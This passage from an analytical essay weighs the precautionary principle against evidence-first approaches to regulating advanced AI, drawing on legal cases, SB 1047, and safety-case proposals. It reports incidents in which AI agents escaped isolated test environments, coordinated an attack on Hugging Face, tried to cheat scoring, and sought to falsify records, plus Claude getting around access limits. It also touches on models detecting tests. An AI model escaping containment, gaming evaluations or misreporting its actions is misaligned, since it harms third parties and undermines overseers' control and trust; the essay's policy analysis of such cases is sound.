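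Steel also requires efficiency, meaning that the least costly of the precautions that pass should be preferred. If testing and a ban would both keep people safe enough, he would choose testing. But if models behave well only because they recognise the tests, testing may not keep people safe enough, and the principle could support a more costly precaution.

Consistency is a fair requirement because it holds the technology and the restriction to the same standard of proof. But the result depends heavily on which harms people count. If the rule covers only extinction, deaths from delayed cures don't count against a ban, however many there are, but if it covers any event that kills a million people, those deaths could count. Steel's method starts from a "safety target" that people choose, so two people with different targets can both be consistent and still disagree about a ban.

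### Gardiner's conditions and advanced AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead limits when a government should take precautions at all. His version of the precautionary principle uses *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

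To avoid such results, Gardiner (2006) would use maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

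**Insecure probabilities.** Advanced AI meets this condition for using maximin. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions, but they help establish this point when they call estimates of existential risk guesses. People who trust the estimates don't need maximin, because they can weigh a risk of, say, 10% directly against the benefits.

The philosopher Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility rather than a far-fetched one. Loss of control over AI probably qualifies, because it has a plausible mechanism and AI companies have already temporarily lost control of systems. But calling a threat realistic comes close to saying that its probability is not negligible, so the condition requires a rough version of the probability estimate that maximin was supposed to avoid.

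**Unacceptable outcomes.** Extinction is plainly unacceptable. But maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours caution only if the worst outcome of caution is better than that of going ahead. If the United States stopped developing advanced AI and another country carried on, that country could still lose control of it and cause extinction. Stopping and continuing would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin would not favour either. An agreement that every country kept would meet this condition much better than a law in one country.

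The condition that the forgone gains be small causes the most trouble, because whether people can disregard the gains depends on the precaution. If a developer spends two months testing whether it can control a new model, the public can keep using the previous one and loses only two months of the improvement, which most people could disregard. A permanent ban on superintelligence, which some campaigners want, would give up every benefit that only superintelligence could provide.

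A long pause is harder to judge. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, to pick a figure only for illustration, a six-month delay would mean five million deaths that it could have prevented. That is a large loss, even though it is less than 0.1 percent of the world's population. Specialised AI might save many of those people anyway. Still, people want advanced AI in large part because they hope for such gains, so a government can't simply assume that they care little about them.

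The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. In his view, people can disregard gains when no gain could make up for the possible loss. Extinction might be such a loss, and then even a permanent ban could meet the condition. But this interpretation would forbid accepting even a small realistic chance of extinction, no matter how great the benefit. Many people would reject that if the benefit were an end to most disease.

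Gardiner's version therefore gives good support to testing before release, uncertain support to a long pause, and little support to a permanent ban unless Aldred is right. Steel complains that the conditions pick out easy cases. Nearly every sensible rule recommends a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, so these cases don't show which rule to follow when a precaution requires giving up more. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution.

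Another rule, *minimax regret*, does count forgone gains. Regret is how far an outcome falls short of what the best choice would have achieved in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Let G be the benefit of safe advanced AI and L the loss if it destroys humanity, both measured against a world without advanced AI. The maximum regret is G for a government that restricts AI and L for one that allows it. If the restriction would work, minimax regret selects it whenever L is greater than G.

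The rule gives the same answer here as treating safety and disaster as equally likely, even though it seems to use no probabilities. Someone who thinks disaster is much less likely than safety has no reason to accept it.

### The proactionary and innovation principles

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. It gives high priority to people's freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under it, governments should count the opportunities a restriction would destroy as fully as the harm it would prevent, and match their measures to the probability and size of the harm.

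The best argument for More's principle is that people have made themselves much safer by inventing things. Vaccines ended smallpox, and countries could give up CFCs because chemists developed substitutes. A general rule against risky innovation would also block some of the inventions that protect people, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. People also learn how safe a technology is largely by using it, so developers who must prove safety before anyone uses their technology may never be able to gather the evidence.

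More's principle is most persuasive for technologies whose failures people can survive and correct. A permanent loss of control over AI would allow no correction, so the argument that people learn by trying a technology supports trying AI only where a failure would stay small.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes AI governance as a choice between a precautionary "red light" and a proactionary "green light", with many mixtures in between. The question is then which light the law should start closer to.

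The innovation principle began as a more modest demand in 2013, when an industry group now called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum started asking EU institutions to fully assess and address how each proposed rule would affect innovation. The European Commission later adopted a version in its own procedures and applied it to AI. One result is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where a company can test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

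An official who drafts a safety law usually has a list of the harms it should prevent, but nobody can list the products that companies will never develop because of the law. A duty to look for those losses is reasonable because it corrects this imbalance without deciding in advance that innovation should take priority.

Critics nonetheless suspect that companies promoted the principle to weaken precaution, and its wording would allow this, since "address" could mean either "consider" or "prevent". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, went further in 2019 and urged governments to reject the precautionary principle for AI and not let speculative concerns hold back concrete benefits. That rule would make uncertainty about harm a reason to proceed, the opposite of Principle 15.

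Precaution and innovation conflict less if precaution rarely means a ban. OECD's *The PP and innovation* notes the criticism that precaution can have a "paralysing effect" on decisions, but gives examples of how to reduce this tension. The Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology and society in the Netherlands, argues that precaution can steer innovation in useful directions if people apply it step by step from an early stage and do not leave it to innovators alone.

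### Kaivanto's case that the weak forms are compatible

The economist Kim Kaivanto gives a mathematical argument that a regulator can follow weak forms of both the precautionary principle and the innovation principle. Under the weak precautionary principle, the regulator must consider the harm from a missed warning even when the science is uncertain, and under the weak innovation principle, it must also consider the harm from a false alarm. A sensible decision takes both harms into account, so the two requirements do not conflict.

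Kaivanto uses *signal detection theory*, which engineers first developed to distinguish radar signals from noise. Suppose scientists have a noisy measure of how dangerous a technology is. Harmless technologies score 0 on average and harmful ones score d, and scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d is, the better scientists can tell the two apart. The regulator restricts any technology that scores above a cutoff.

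As in the error-cost formula, let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, C the cost of a needless restriction and L the extra loss from a missed warning. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

x* = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)C / (pL)].

If the two errors have equal expected losses, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the averages. If instead d is 1, the probability of harm is 1%, and a missed warning is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to about −4.1. Even a harmless technology would score below that only about once in 50,000 times, so the regulator has no reason to wait for the score and should restrict at once. Kaivanto identifies this extreme with weak precaution.

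If the expected costs are equally lopsided in the other direction, the regulator should allow the technology without waiting, which is the weak form of the innovation principle. Between the extremes, the regulator should wait and monitor because the evidence can still change the decision. The strong forms don't fit this scheme because they treat one error as infinitely bad, so nothing on the other side can outweigh it.

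In the model, d approaches zero as science becomes less able to tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. The evidence then stops mattering, and the decision depends only on the error-cost threshold. A small difference in how people weigh those costs can separate those who want a ban from those who want no restrictions at all. Kaivanto expects the same polarisation when people stop trusting the science. This seems to describe the argument over advanced AI fairly well.

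Kaivanto also shows that we cannot judge whether precaution is justified without specifying the measure, because errors about a ban and errors about a testing rule have different consequences. Each measure must then pass a separate test of whether its benefits exceed its costs. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that cost-benefit analysis can sometimes support a precautionary approach to AI, although critics usually cite such analysis against precaution.

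Kaivanto's argument shows that a regulator can follow both weak principles without contradiction. It is less useful for deciding what to do about the most capable AI, as Kaivanto partly concedes. People disagree about every number in the formula, and they can't add up the losses from each error because they can't list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Kaivanto therefore thinks sandboxes suit specific applications of AI rather than the general models behind them. The two weak principles are also compatible partly because neither assigns the burden of proof, which is what More and the Wingspread participants disagree about.

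### What international courts have decided

International courts have accepted precaution more readily than a reversed burden of proof. In 1995, after France announced a new series of underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a 1974 case. The court refused because the earlier case concerned atmospheric tests.

Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote a dissent, which is not binding. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), he thought it made sense to reverse the burden when the possible damage is irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the information about it. The parents in *Schaffer v. Weast* made a similar argument about their school district. The argument is stronger against a government that tests nuclear weapons in secret, since New Zealand had no right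 to inspect French records.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina complained that a Uruguayan pulp mill was polluting the river between the two countries, and argued that this approach required Uruguay to prove that the mill would do no significant damage. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty that governs the river, but it still required Argentina to prove its claims. It found that Argentina had not shown that Uruguay broke its duty to prevent pollution. The judges did expect Uruguay to provide evidence in its possession, which addresses part of Weeramantry's worry.

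Countries can still agree to reverse the burden for a particular danger. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report scientific studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. The treaty itself imposed this duty, so no court had to infer it from a general principle.

### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

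Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to act against existential risk from AI. Their argument has these steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it now reaches beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies.
2. Many AI experts warn of extinction, so the threat is serious and irreversible enough to trigger the principle.
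3. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people abroad.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI, even though scientists disagree about the danger.

Courts have not settled whether precaution is a general principle of international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must take precautions over seabed mining when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". EU courts apply precaution to health and consumer safety as well as the environment. But in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues cite that ruling and a scholar who thinks the principle covers only the environment.

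The step about the right to life has better support, but most of it comes from cases about familiar dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has held states responsible for failing to protect people from a rubbish dump that exploded, from mudslides and from a flooded reservoir. Officials knew these disasters could happen because similar ones had happened before. The UN Human Rights Committee has endorsed a precautionary approach to protecting life, but in a passage about climate change and environmental damage.

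In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), Torres Strait Islanders complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable. Druzin and colleagues cite the case because the committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away. But most of the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period gave Australia time to protect the islands. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on advanced AI, although this would be less convincing if the last chance to keep control of it might come well before any visible harm.

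*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) supports a narrower duty. A father and son lived near a gold mine that used cyanide, and they could not prove that it had made the son's asthma worse. The European Court of Human Rights still held that Romania had violated their right to private and family life, because it had not properly assessed the mine's risks or informed the public. By analogy, a state that did not try to find out whether its AI companies were endangering people might be breaking the law even if nobody could prove the danger. The state would have to investigate and disclose the risks, and perhaps supervise the companies, but it would not have to impose a ban.

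The case for reversing the burden is much weaker. Druzin and colleagues admit that this interpretation "has not yet received sufficient international support", and they cite *Pulp Mills* against it. They still consider it logical to make AI developers prove their products are safe, since developers should understand them before selling them. That reasoning supports creating a new rule but doesn't show that states have already accepted one.

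Enforcement would also be difficult in the two countries that lead in AI. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it, but on terms that generally prevent people from relying on it in American courts. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life binds every state as customary law, which is probably correct. But no international human rights court can order either country to regulate its AI companies.

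## The case for making regulators show evidence of harm first

Many people think governments should have to show evidence that AI is dangerous before they restrict it, a position they usually call "evidence-based policy". Most accept that advanced AI could do great harm. But they expect that laws against a poorly understood harm won't prevent it, and they think a guess doesn't justify a law that makes people lose money or freedom.

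### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI, over OpenAI's opposition. The bill would have created a state board to oversee developers of the largest AI models and required those developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

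In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing.

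Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Some of the bill's other opponents set a stricter standard for evidence of harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

Evidence about a trajectory can exist before any harm does, so a speculative risk could meet Newsom's standard, but he didn't say how much evidence would be enough. His complaint about small models is also a reason for a broader law rather than for more evidence. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, made a similar point in a press release from California State Senate District 11. He complained that Newsom faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and he called it absurd to suggest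 that the bill had no empirical basis.

### A high standard for "highly committal" policy

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement on how much evidence AI laws should require. They wrote that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They feared that major legislation could otherwise do more harm than good.

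They didn't define "highly committal", but it presumably means policy that is expensive or hard to reverse. The error-cost formula also sets a higher bar for costlier measures. But it lowers the bar for graver harms, while their standard doesn't mention the size of the harm. An expensive law to reduce a small risk of extinction could therefore be justified under the formula but fail their standard.

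Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to prepare rather than wait. They called for more research, more openness from developers, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring of real-world misuse. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match policy responses to possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific ability. People who disagree about how likely a development is can still agree on what to do if it happens. The newsletter Transformer compared the blueprint to "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model gains certain abilities.

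After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17, and other experts to help produce the trajectory analysis he wanted (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It argued that evidence includes modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm, and noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause terrible damage.

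The California report also found that the evidence for some speculative risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and there was new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them. The report took no position on any bill, but it recommended public disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires disclosure and incident reports.

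Bommasani and colleagues also described how waiting can do harm. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the computers on the internet, but it copied itself out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about weak security for years, but by the time the internet became a commercial network, its basic design was very hard to change.

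In July 2025, many of the same researchers published an article in *Science* acknowledging that people have sometimes used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing. They wanted policy to help produce evidence faster. According to the research institute Stanford HAI, they also thought governments could help experts form a scientific consensus, including about what remains uncertain. By then their position was much closer to requiring information now and restricting later than to waiting for harm.

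### Marginal risk

These researchers especially want evidence of *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds to what existing tools already make possible. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if a search engine can find the same explanation in a minute.

Suppose researchers ask two groups to plan a laboratory procedure, one using only the internet and the other also using an AI model. If 10% of the first group and 12% of the second succeed, the model has raised the success rate by two percentage points. Citing only the 12% would greatly overstate the model's contribution.

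This standard of proof is demanding because an alarming example is not enough without a comparison. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would require it for any new kind of AI regulation. In December 2024 he argued that discussion of AI's marginal risks still relied heavily on hypotheticals.

The concept of marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds beyond existing tools, makes Hansson's test of alternative causes measurable. It works well for misuse, where a criminal could use other tools. It helps much less with a permanent loss of control, because existing tools such as search engines could not take control. Almost all of that risk is therefore marginal, and its size is still difficult to estimate.

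The result also depends on the baseline. If ten successive models each raised the success rate in the example by two percentage points, the rate would climb from 10% to 30%, but a regulator who compared each model only with the previous one would see only two-point increases. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this by comparing AI with earlier technologies such as search engines. Regulators would have to keep that baseline even after powerful AI models become ordinary tools.

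### The argument from legitimacy

Arvind Narayanan, another of the 17, gives a moral reason for putting the burden of proof on regulators. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Sayash Kapoor say that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a prediction owes people an explanation, unlike someone who predicts the winner of a horse race.

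Their example is a rule against releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies who would benefit from such models would lose the most under the rule, and the government would have to persuade them to accept that loss because of a speculative future risk.

This argument doesn't assume that the risk is low. Even if a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction were correct, officials who could not justify it would still lack a good enough reason to impose it on people who disagreed. The philosopher John Rawls held the related view that citizens deciding fundamental political questions should appeal to widely accepted beliefs, and to the conclusions of science only when those conclusions are uncontroversial.

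The principle is most convincing when it stops governments from imposing a religion or a moral doctrine. If it also applied to predictions, it would rule out too much government action. Reasonable economists disagree about the effects of raising interest rates, and reasonable doctors disagreed about closing schools in 2020, but governments had to decide anyway. Even under the benzene decision, regulators could rely on cautious assumptions with reputable scientific support, and many reputable scientists take loss of control over AI seriously.

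People who neither build nor buy AI are owed a justification too. A company that releases a model it considers safe exposes them to whatever risk remains, and reasonable people can reject its belief that the model is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company, unlike a state, can't fine or imprison anyone. That is a difference, but the state decides whether the company may expose people to the risk. Their argument shows that officials must give reasons others can examine, but not that those reasons must include harm that has already happened.

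### A test for "extraordinary" interventions

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. He concluded that it is not, partly because its new abilities surprise even its developers, and that this could justify extraordinary rules to keep dangerous products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which explains what makes a government intervention extraordinary:

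- It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate rather than harm that anyone has demonstrated, especially if a less restrictive measure would work.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution. They consider American export controls on AI chips modest and place voluntary government testing of models before release fairly low on the scale. Licensing every powerful model would rank much higher.

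One example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The US government feared criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that such software include a "backdoor" for officials, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later government decisions undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

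Officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but they underestimated what everyone else would do with it. Much of the cost of restricting it would have fallen on businesses that barely existed yet. Still, a single case, chosen after the outcome was known, doesn't show how often restrictions turn out badly. Society can also survive criminals sending secret messages, so the example offers little guidance about irreversible harms.

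Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would last. The main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can catch up within months, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to control more and more models and research, so it is fair to ask people who want such controls where they would stop.

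Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not use the most advanced models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer. No law prevented it from using the American models, but a legal restriction could have the same effect.

The test is designed for misuse, and it sets a lower bar for rules about loss of control. If an AI system escapes, the developer that built and ran it is directly responsible. If a legislature held hearings and then passed a law requiring developers to contain their own systems, the only extraordinary thing about the law would be that it was precautionary. Once a system had escaped, the law would no longer be precautionary.

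### Casper and colleagues on biased evidence

The fairness of a high evidentiary standard depends on the evidence people can get. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the evidence about AI is biased in ways that would lead governments to systematically neglect some risks.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also have a reason not to write down dangers at all, since an opponent could use the documents in court.

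Researchers also learn most about what is easy to measure. They can test whether an AI model insults a group, but subtler prejudice is harder to detect and often survives training that removes the insults. They have even less to measure when a harm has no precedent. A long run of success can also make people overconfident, as it did before the *Challenger* disaster.

Industry money may influence which questions researchers ask. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found a large majority of computer science professors had worked for big technology companies or taken their money. They also point out that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had commercial ties that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The 2025 *Science* article did list its authors' outside positions. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to check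 the argument for a high standard of evidence, but they don't refute it.

A developer's silence is less reassuring when it discloses selectively. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. Hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 9% if the developer would reveal such a tendency 90% of the time, but only to about 47% if the developer would reveal it 10% of the time.

Research can also be biased toward finding danger, since some foundations pay researchers specifically to look for it. Biased evidence is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is high.

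Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI. But they think it is a reason to hurry with "process" rules, which govern how developers work, such as requirements to document and report risks. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule.

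This distinction partly answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 sorted models by size. If a rule only requires reports, sorting models badly means some companies do unnecessary paperwork. SB 1047 would have required more than reports, so his complaint still partly applied. Casper and colleagues are also closer to the people they criticise than their tone suggests, since both want more disclosure now and more evidence before a costly restriction.

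### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare his statement with what politicians wrote about SB 1047.

By 1965 there was plenty of evidence that smoking was harmful. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, studies in the 1950s linked it to lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link to lung cancer in 1964. Tobacco companies' own research had also found that smoking was harmful, but in public they emphasised the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous".

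A high evidentiary standard would have supported strong action on tobacco by 1964 at the latest. Tobacco companies delayed that action by denying that the evidence met the standard. Loss of control over AI has no comparable record of deaths, so an honest official could apply the same standard and find that the evidence falls short.

Fossil fuels are a closer match. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels, long before most people could see such damage. Between 63% and 83% of later warming projections by ExxonMobil's scientists proved accurate. A government that insisted on seeing the harm first would have waited decades to act. But those scientists could rely on well-tested physics and measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, and forecasters of advanced AI have nothing comparable.

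Today's opponents of regulation sound like past ones, but that is also weak evidence that they are wrong. Some people who ask for more evidence turn out to be right, like the adviser who suggested stockpiling the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

The comparison with tobacco is more useful as a warning about who holds the evidence. Tobacco companies knew things about their products that the public did not, and AI companies know far more than anyone else about their unreleased models. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, but they conclude from the tobacco case that outsiders need to be able to check what companies claim.

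### Evidence of a harm that has not happened

An observation is evidence that people could permanently lose control of AI only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Smaller failures can count as evidence if they share some steps with the feared disaster, and several occurred in 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. But the report found that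 they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

People who want early restrictions can fairly infer from the attack that a leading developer's barriers can fail before a model's release, and that AI agents can work together towards something nobody asked for. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Calling it a major warning shot is reasonable, but the attack alone cannot support the prediction that it might be the last.

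People who want evidence of harm first can point out that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to gain lasting power, and that people regained control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering. She thinks talk of machines with their own intentions helps it avoid responsibility. If she is right, the attack is weak evidence about superintelligence. It is still a good reason to require basic precautions, because one of the world's leading developers did not take them.

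OpenAI's disclosure of the attack also led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, about one per 47,000 runs, in which its model Claude had reached the open internet and compromised real systems, according to Fortune (2026). The earliest was in April, so the evidence had existed for months before anyone looked for it.

OpenAI was unusually open in this voluntary investigation, but it could still remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This supports Casper and colleagues' worry about selective disclosure.

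In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic judged that Claude's actions were misaligned but narrow. Claude never tried to hide what it had done and sometimes tried to stop the task. The company thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For example, Claude got around limits on its access to data and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal impact. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

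The small amount of damage and the company's willingness to publish are somewhat reassuring. But the October cases suggest that Claude sometimes ignores limits outside hacking exercises too. Neither side can infer how often much more capable models would do the same, or whether people could still stop them.

We would expect incidents like these if AI were on course to escape human control, but also if companies were merely careless about security, so the incidents do little to show which is true. They are strong evidence that developers do not reliably keep their systems within the limits they set. That evidence is enough to justify a law requiring developers to isolate their agents and report escapes. Such a law would not be extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's test, because it would respond to demonstrated failures by the companies responsible. Justifying an order to halt all new models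 would require evidence that such failures are likely to become permanent.

The two sides might have argued less about what the incidents meant if they had agreed beforehand what would count as evidence. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 could have listed AI agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company, along with the rule that would follow. An entry for halting a model altogether would be much harder to write, because the sign of danger would have to be clear enough to justify the halt and early enough for it to work.

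## The case for making developers show safety first

A regulator who must wait for a clear sign of danger may get it too late to act. Many AI researchers would therefore put the burden of proof on the company, which could not go ahead with its most capable systems until it had given good evidence that they are safe. If the evidence were missing or unclear, the company would have to hold the system back.

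### Why developers would carry the burden

Supporters of this rule rely on four facts about AI companies. The companies create the risk by building the systems. They know far more about those systems than outsiders do. They profit from a release, while much of any harm would fall on other people. And they can produce evidence more easily than anyone else, because they can test a model, look inside it and change how they train it.

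These facts support different duties. A company's knowledge and its access to the model are good reasons to make it produce evidence, but they don't show that it should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice expected Uruguay to provide the evidence it had but left the burden of proof on Argentina. The company's profit is a reason to make it justify the risk it imposes and to have someone else judge that justification.

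The argument for ruling against the company when the evidence is evenly balanced is that a regulator can end a needless delay, but nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control. This argument applies only to systems that could plausibly do irreversible harm, and the main proposals exempt most software.

### How much proof the main proposals require

The best-known version of the idea is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They had circulated a first version in October 2023. They wrote that we cannot treat the powerful AI systems now coming as "safe unless proven unsafe", because tests easily miss problems and governments may not develop enough expertise in time. They proposed that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks "within acceptable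 limits", as companies already do for aircraft and medical devices. Governments would set the limits, employ experts and auditors to check the evidence, and hold developers liable if their claims later proved false.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) tried to make "acceptable" more precise. Under affirmative safety, a developer has to give evidence of safety, and can't just point to the absence of clear evidence of danger. A regulator would list the risks and set a maximum probability for each. In the paper's examples, a developer would have to keep the risk of AI systems escaping human control below 1 in 100,000, and the risk of an unprecedented concentration of power below 1 in 1,000.

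The numbers are only illustrations, but they don't specify what period or activity they cover, as a real rule would have to. The comparable standard for American nuclear reactors is a rate of less than one expected case of core damage in 10,000 years. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 for each model and companies build 100 models, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 1,000. The rule is far stricter if the limit covers everything a company ever does. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that killed all 8 billion people alive equals 80,000 expected deaths.

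In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than its 2023 letter asking for a pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that companies can build such AI safely and control it, and strong public support for going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed.

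| Proposal | What it covers | Who must be persuaded | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | The few most powerful AI systems | Regulators | Risks within limits that governments set |
| Wasil and colleagues | High-risk advanced AI | Regulators | A maximum probability for each risk |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus on safety, plus public support |

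A developer can work towards a numerical target but has much less control over a consensus, because scientists can withhold agreement for bad reasons as well as good ones. The statement also doesn't define "broad" or specify which scientists count. If "broad" meant near-unanimity, a few dissenters could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely.

The demand for public support is meant to secure consent, not to set a standard of proof. A company could have excellent evidence of safety and still fail to meet the demand because people don't want superintelligence. In effect, the signatories apply the standard of justification that Narayanan and Kapoor set for governments to companies that expose everyone to a risk.

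The institute published a poll of Americans along with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed based on the second figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since people can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without objecting to the race. The 64% is better evidence, though it comes from an organisation that campaigns for that policy.

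### How a safety case works

Developers would normally present their evidence as a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to a particular context of use, so a company that gives an old model new tools may need a new safety case.

Suppose a company wants to run an AI agent on its own computers for three months to write software. A very short safety case might look like this:

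- **Claim:** The chance that the agent gets onto the open internet and does serious damage is at most 1 in 10,000.
- **Argument:** To do that, the agent would have to break out of its isolated environment and also get past a monitoring system that alerts staff in time to stop it.
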